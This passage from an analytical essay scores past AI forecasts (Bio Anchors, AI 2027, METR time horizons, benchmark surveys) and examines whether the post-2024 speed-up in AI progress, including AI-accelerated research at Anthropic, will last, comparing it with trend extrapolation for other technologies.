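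Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The critics think a method that gives absurd answers at both extremes should be trusted less in the middle too. They also see reasoning models as the kind of new method that Bio Anchors left out. Astral Codex Ten thinks the change these models brought was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

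The critics seem right about the requirement. Averaging several guesses reduces error only if the guesses are at least somewhat informative, and nothing since 2020 has shown that these are. The record on growth supports Cotra's approach, but not her numbers. Yudkowsky expected an earlier date than Cotra did, partly because he thought people would find something better than deep learning if it wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s. So far, deep learning itself seems to be succeeding earlier than that.

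### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many dated, measurable predictions, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own predictions. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at publication, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June 2025. It reached that value in October, so two months of predicted growth took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

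Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the method, and settled on about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% (the median was 84%), but they considered this a worse indicator. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the headline figure to about 75%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a later range of 70 to 90%.

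These averages combine very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error. Anyone who relied on the forecast in April 2025 was using the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast, while 1.04 is the fairer score for the underlying model.

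In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and then rises to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, these stages would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and hiring to slow, so they moved the 65% window to mid-2028 through mid-2030. All these dates assume that the scenario is right about everything except speed. The graded predictions cover the period before AI does most of the research, so they can't show whether the later stages would follow.

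Being behind schedule is also less of a failure than it sounds because, as Todd notes, the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

A single figure for the pace of progress can also hide large differences between quantities. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the measured speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's range was wide, but the research speed-up is the quantity that matters most to the rest of the scenario.

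### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by year-end. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

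Cotra gave up on that forecast in March. Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. By then, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the test, as Newsroom America reports, so the result may not show that the January forecast was very accurate and the March correction a mistake.

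The earlier switch to the task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had lowered one model's horizon by 57% and raised another's by 55%. If the November change shifted the best model's horizon by up to that much in either direction, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to between 17 and 63 hours on the old ones. Cotra's January range includes 17 hours but not 63.

METR's doubling time suggests that the higher figure is closer. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow about 5.7-fold in the nine months from February to November. A horizon of 27 hours in November would therefore imply about five hours for the best model in February, less than half of Opus 4.6's 12. Starting from 12 hours instead gives 68 hours by November and about 90 by the end of December. If so, January's forecast was too low and March's was nearly right. But the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, since the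 interval for Opus 4.6 went down to 5.3 hours. Only results from a single task set could settle this.

Even then, a forecast of a 100-hour time horizon might be hard to score. Cotra doubts that the measure stays meaningful for work that takes several weeks, because people can usually split such projects into shorter pieces. An AI that can do each piece might finish the whole project without being very good at sustained work.

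By contrast, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. This had not happened by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year.

### A year of benchmark predictions

In the best scored survey, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. In the table, the starting scores on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model.

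| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
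| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This is a good result for a year in which some scores doubled or tripled. The Cybench forecast was off partly because some forecasters thought the test was hard and didn't extend its existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because strong hacking skills would bring more scrutiny.

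The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling from the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would still have fallen well short.

The respondents were not typical. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about transformative AI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Accuracy on the benchmark questions is therefore very little reason to prefer one group's long-range dates.

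### Panels, researchers and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel called LEAP. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP includes over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with very good records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

Todd, who is on the panel, found that most of its members' forecasts were much too low. They thought the best 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

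Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is a little too broad. His figure of 40% for the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's, and the median respondent to the AI Digest's survey predicted exactly that. The same respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as did *AI 2027*. Experts, superforecasters and the public commonly underestimated progress, but people who already followed AI trends closely predicted a single year's progress fairly well.

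According to Todd, superforecasters did worse than AI experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about wars, elections and treaties, where it is often right to assume that little will change. Relying on them to forecast AI benchmarks was also an extrapolation, since it assumed that their skill would carry over to a different kind of question.

Everyone did worst on mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. One question was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054, or about 29 years after the survey. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, after 21 months, in September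 2026. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

| Forecast | Predicted |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters, requires an AI to find the solution independently and a journal to publish it. The LEAP question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also counts substantial help from AI. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

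One event can't refute a probability below 100%, and the LEAP median was above 50%. But a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only 4% in the first year. All four forecasts therefore gave a low probability to what happened, and it seems unlikely that they were all just unlucky. Todd thinks his mistake was expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new ideas.

Forecasters had been similarly surprised before. In 2021, Steinhardt helped commission forecasts of AI progress on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. Progress was much faster than the forecasters predicted (Steinhardt 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*).

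The 27-year error also affects how much weight to give other forecasts by AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A group that was wrong by 27 years about one ability could easily be wrong about all of them together. However, mathematics may be a special case because developers can train AI heavily on problems whose answers software can check, so we can't assume that forecasts about plumbing or management are wrong by as much.

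### What these scores can test

Many of the forecasts were too low because progress sped up. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers about halfway between that trend and the slower one. Cotra similarly started from the long-run trend in January 2026 and adjusted upward. Ten forecasts that were too low for this same reason are closer to one mistake than to ten separate ones. The forecasters also use the same data from METR and Epoch AI, and some of them appear repeatedly in these forecasts. Cotra, for example, came third in the AI Digest's survey.

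Extending the most recent trend would have worked for most benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that forecasters should always do so, because it is one episode and we know in hindsight which slope continued. Whether it worked for time horizons is less clear. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours in November 2025. A year of growth from there gives 16 hours at the old seven-month doubling time, 34 at METR's rate for models since 2023, and 82 at its rate for models since 2024. The November 2026 figure was 27 hours, between the first two, though it was measured on different tasks.

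No single correction works for every earlier forecast. Bio Anchors should have predicted growth almost twice as fast, measured in orders of magnitude, while *AI 2027* should have predicted progress about a quarter slower.

Results also depend on who chooses the forecasts. Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions and finds a much worse record. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four that failed included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are too few for the 20% success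 rate to mean much, but most of the failures concerned jobs and real work, while the one success was a test score.

Most of these forecasts also looked only one or two years ahead. Even Bio Anchors has been tested over only six years, which cover about half of its twelve orders of magnitude. Within that range, the record supports the first link in the argument for transformative AI, that inputs keep growing, since Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware. It also gives good short-range support to the second link, that more input improves measured performance. Forecasters who expected benchmark scores to keep rising were right, and most errors were underestimates.

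There is hardly any forecasting record for the third link, from measured performance to transformative effects. The closest evidence is AI revenue, which grew faster than most forecasters expected and suggests that customers find AI increasingly useful. But that revenue, at $100 billion a year, is about a thousandth of the world economy. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP and employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. That prediction is consistent with expecting an economic transformation in 2030 or none this century, so its success doesn't favor either view.

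## Whether the causes behind the trend stay the same

Many AI forecasts were too low because progress sped up after 2024. Whether the faster pace will last depends on its causes, which are harder to measure than the pace itself.

Effective compute grows because developers spend more on each training run, a dollar buys more computation, runs last longer, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Figures in Astral Codex Ten's check of Bio Anchors allow a rough estimate of how much the first three contributed. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while the forecast's inputs implied 2.8-fold. Those inputs were close on spending and hardware prices but left out the growing length of runs, so longer runs probably account for the missing factor of about 1.3. If hardware prices fell about as fast as Cotra assumed, halving every 2.5 years, they account for another factor of 1.3, which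 leaves about 2.1 for spending.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per run | 2.1 | 31% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3 | 12% |
| Longer runs | 1.3 | 11% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46% |

Longer training runs are the easiest of these causes to rule out as a lasting one. At this rate, a three-month run would grow to a year in a little over five years, and at that length a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods before starting.

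Algorithms may matter even more than the table suggests. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Many of this year's Claude models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

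### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by picking a level of performance and comparing how much compute it took to reach at two dates. Training models with old and new methods side by side gives a cleaner comparison, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly do it at small scale.

Ho and colleagues estimate the rate at about sixfold a year, using their combined benchmark scale. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. But the difference matters a lot in a compute model. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, a sixfold rate makes effective compute grow about 22-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, which shortens the time needed to cover Bio Anchors' twelve orders of magnitude from twelve years to nine.

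One reason estimates differ is that the rate depends on the task, as Cotra's reliance on an old image-recognition test showed. It also depends on which stage of training the measure covers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists pretraining losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
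| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scores 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' scale, about 11 months of progress at the average rate, but a comparison of their losses would show no progress. Some of the gain came from extra compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at run time, so not all of it was algorithmic. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

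The rate also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who compares the old and new designs at 10²⁵ would credit the algorithm with a factor of 4. But if compute had stayed at 10²⁰, developers would have gained only 10%.

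This is a problem for forecasts in which AI rapidly improves algorithms while compute stays fixed, because some of the past improvement appeared only as compute grew. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for such rapid improvement, but only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute hardly grows in that time. This is a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would show whether it is right.

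### If public estimates of compute are too high

Kaplan's statement is a problem for models fitted to outside estimates of Anthropic's compute. Suppose outsiders estimated that a 2026 model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it really used 10²⁶. Training compute would then have grown 2.6-fold a year since GPT-3, which used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, rather than 3.4-fold. The model's abilities are the same either way, so better algorithms must account for the difference. If the error built up evenly over the six years, an estimate that algorithms improved 3.0-fold a year should have been 3.9-fold. If it all arose in the last two years, the estimate for those years should have been 6.7-fold.

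The two corrections cancel in a model that only extends the total, so the date barely moves, but they don't cancel in a model that treats the inputs separately. If bigger runs contributed less to past growth, a shortage of money or chips would take away less of the future growth. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress, including the sixfold figure, also depend on estimates of training compute, so they are probably too low where they used inflated figures for recent models.

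Compute still matters. The 10²⁶ figure covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute, so the sources of growth in the first table aren't independent.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The next table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by another six orders of magnitude if some sources of growth stopped. It gives two rates of algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's older figure and Ho and colleagues' newer one.

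| What stops growing | Algorithms 3-fold a year | Algorithms 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Spending | 8.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Spending and length of runs | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10.8 years | 10.8 years |

The delays in the middle rows are probably too short, because algorithms would improve more slowly if developers couldn't buy more compute for experiments.

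Money is unlikely to limit single training runs soon. At the price Cotra assumed for 2025, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $250 million. If that cost grew 2.1-fold a year, it would take more than nine years to reach her limit on spending, one percent of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion. A company's total computing, including experiments and serving customers, is more tightly limited, because it all depends on the same chips, electricity and financing, and factories and power plants take years to build. Data could become scarce too. Developers can generate new training problems for reinforcement learning, but mostly in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

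Financial evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Over October and November an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, about returns on AI spending and about delays to data centers, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). But in November the chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year before, with about 93% of it from data centers. (The figures come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026.)

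A doubling in a year is close to the 2.1-fold growth in spending per run, so purchases had not slowed by then. But revenue comes from orders that customers placed earlier, while share prices depend on what investors expect later. If a fall in share prices makes data centers harder to finance, it would affect training compute only after a delay.

The other main argument for a slowdown is that the faster trend since 2024 came from a change that can happen only once. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, around the time developers began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning went from 1% of training compute to 40% in two years while total compute grew 3.6-fold a year, then compute for reinforcement learning grew about 23-fold a year. Its share could rise only another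 2.5-fold before reaching 100%, so its growth would soon have to slow to the rate of total compute.

*METR Time Horizons* gives three possible readings of the faster trend: the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, AI can reach top scores on the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, or generally capable AI is on track for the late 2020s.

Early evidence was consistent with reinforcement learning having a modest effect. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, and he had thought this might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. The scale-up brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

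Since then, the one-time shift has explained the data poorly. METR's horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, and Anthropic's index rose faster after October 2025 than in an earlier period that already included the first reasoning models. If the shift were running out, progress should have slowed. But outsiders don't know how much compute now goes to reinforcement learning, so the shift may not be over.

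Another one-off explanation, from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Claude Mythos might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't rule this out, since Mythos may be one of the exceptions to the 10²⁶ figure. But according to Mowshowitz, a single jump at Mythos fits only the public models, and when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, scores kept rising faster after Mythos.

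### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence for a lasting speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI.

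METR estimates that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the speed-up would not be real, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Other reasons METR gives for why it could be wrong include an unusually slow earlier period and tests that are close to saturated.

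METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make the pace 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation with the all-developer figure gives 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so METR's finding would be much of a surprise only on the higher figure.

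The public can't check which is closer, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, even by people who saw it. The public index supports a wide range, which METR narrows using its own judgement and good access. That deserves weight, but anyone who treats "twice as fast" as a measurement is mostly relying on METR's judgement.

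Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Still, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and researchers told METR they had seen only "signs of life".

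### Whether compute for experiments limits the effect

AI can write code and propose ideas quickly, but researchers still have to test the ideas, which takes compute. If compute is the main constraint, even a huge increase in research labor speeds up progress only slightly.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. For AI to double the pace of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before, since training compute has not sped up. Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, and doubling or tripling it takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor required to about 10 times as much by now. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

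The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the pace rises with the square root of labor. More generally, if the pace rises as labor to the power α, the speed-up in labor that AI must supply is as follows.

| α | For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast | For 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 243 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 |

An α of 0.2 is typical in METR's short timelines model. With that value, METR's finding would require AI to make researchers about a hundred times as fast, which nobody at Anthropic reports. So experiments limit progress less than an α of 0.2 implies, or AI helps in some way other than adding labor (for example, by making each experiment cheaper), or the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report fits an α of about 0.4, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

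A July note by Kwa (2026) estimates the speedup from code output instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. With α at 0.5, a twofold uplift raises the pace of algorithmic progress by about 40% and of overall progress by about 20%, far less than a doubling. Explaining METR's result would take most of Cotra's tenfold uplift.

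*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is probably the most important claim for anyone extending the trend, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. On Cotra's argument, ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace. If AI research skill stalled for a while, the speed-up would fade even if the tools got no worse.

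### Refitting a model to its own surprise

The AI Futures Model includes this feedback from AI to research. But in August 2026 even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up the team now infers from METR's report. Three ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder had given similar dates, but all three used the same model of how automation affects research, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error in that model.

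To refit the model, Lifland and colleagues kept its equations and parameter ranges and discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version would have reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in time. The remaining runs give a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The team checked this against simpler methods, including extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated, which gives late 2027. All the forecasters now think 2027 is the likely year.

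Discarding runs that contradict the evidence is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and it is appropriate if the model's form is correct and only its parameter values were uncertain. But an outcome that had a 4% chance under the model is also evidence about the form. Suppose a forecaster initially saw a 10% chance of a serious structural error, and a 30% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up if there was such an error. After the speed-up, the chance of a structural error rises to about 45% (0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.036)). Filtering the runs can't show this, because every run uses the same equations.

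The surviving runs are also unusual because they come from the edge of the parameter ranges, where the modelers had least reason to choose their distributions carefully. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own, though taste and independence are different skills. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, that one extra data point moved the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the surviving runs.

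Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as more exact than it is. METR's range of 1.3 to 3, with 80% due to AI, corresponds to an AI speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.6. A better method would keep all the runs and weight each by how well it fits the whole range. Because the original model assigned much more probability to low speed-ups than to high ones, this would probably give later dates than February 2027, though still earlier than August's.

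The refit is a reasonable update, but it doesn't fix the model. The team used the November figure to choose the runs, so that figure can no longer serve as an out-of-sample test, and the refitted model needs to predict something new. The extra speed from AI rose 3.5-fold, from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November. Another such rise would mean progress at about 3.5 times the old pace by May 2027. If a second assessment found only about twice the old pace, that would be strong evidence against the curve behind the 2027 dates, well before anyone had built a superhuman researcher.

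### How developers respond

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts partly to argue for such a slowdown. People may change the trend because of what they expect from it, just as they adjust to policies in Lucas's critique.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan replied that companies need several measures because loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warns that developers could shift the loss figures by changing how they train or test, and that a cap on loss would push development toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Under such a cap, the pretraining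 trend would flatten while capabilities kept growing, so a compute model fitted to the earlier relationship between the two would underestimate progress.

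## How trend extrapolation has performed for other technologies

Most scored forecasts of AI looked only a year or two ahead. Many other technologies have price records that go back decades, so researchers can test extrapolation over much longer periods by hindcasting. They pick a past date, fit a trend to the data available by then, extend it, and compare the result with what followed. For example, a hindcast from 1985 might use memory chip prices from 1979 to 1985 to predict the price in 1995. Repeating this from every starting year can produce hundreds of forecast errors from a single price series.

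### Rival laws of improvement

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum and transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The best-known formulas were a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

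Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve to 37,745 forecast errors. On that curve, a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of almost 3 after twenty. Forecast errors depended much less on the formula than on the technology. One formula, which combined time and production, fit past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

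Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years, and both laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only if production's growth rate changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every four years, Moore's law still predicts a 20% fall every two years, but Wright's law predicts a 20% fall every four years.

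In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) confirmed this with 51 technologies. Although they used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those from a plain time trend. They also stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall.

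AI forecasters face the same problem, with compute in place of production. As long as compute grows smoothly, trends over time and trends over compute both fit the past data, so good forecasts from either are little evidence about what would happen if spending slowed.

### How errors grow with distance

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how large the errors of a simple trend forecast should be, then tests that calculation against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead.

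In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so cost doesn't drift back to an old trend line. A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the trend and extends it from the latest value. After τ years, the forecast contains two errors:

- New shocks have accumulated. Each has variance σ², so τ of them have variance σ²τ.
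- The estimated trend was slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year for τ years, which makes the variance σ²τ²/m.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up. The standard error of the forecast is therefore

σ√(τ + τ²/m)

A wrong slope and new shocks contribute equally to forecast error when τ = m, meaning the forecast reaches as far ahead as its data go back. In longer forecasts, the wrong slope contributes more.

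Real errors were larger than this, with a mean squared error about twice what the model predicts without correlated shocks. Farmer and Lafond made two corrections, one for estimating σ from only a few years of data and one for correlated shocks, since one unusually good year tends to follow another. The table shows both versions for seven years of data, though the corrected figures are only approximate for so short a period.

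| Years ahead | Basic formula | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1σ | 1.3σ |
| 4 | 2.5σ | 3.9σ |
| 10 | 4.9σ | 8.0σ |

The corrected formula matched the hindcasts well at almost every distance. This is not a fully independent test, because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to fit those same hindcasts, but they had to fit all 20 distances with a single value.

One forecast used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year, to project the price from 2013 to 2030. The expected fall was about 5.5-fold, with a standard error of a factor of about 2.8. The forecast included a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

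They also found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they tested in detail. If the underlying rates had often changed permanently, old data would have made the forecasts worse. The improvement is a reason not to rely only on the latest part of a trend.

### The formula applied to AI time horizons

METR's time horizon data go back far enough for a rough calculation. The first three values below come from the copy of METR's data in *AI Doubling Rate*, and the last two come from METR's newer task set.

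| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | |
| davinci-002 (GPT-3) | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.7 |

Over these seven years the horizon doubled about 14 times, or twice a year. The variation around that average has a σ of about one doubling, so the errors in the previous table can be read as doublings. The corrected standard error is 3.9 doublings (a factor of 15) four years ahead and 8 doublings (a factor of about 250) ten years ahead.

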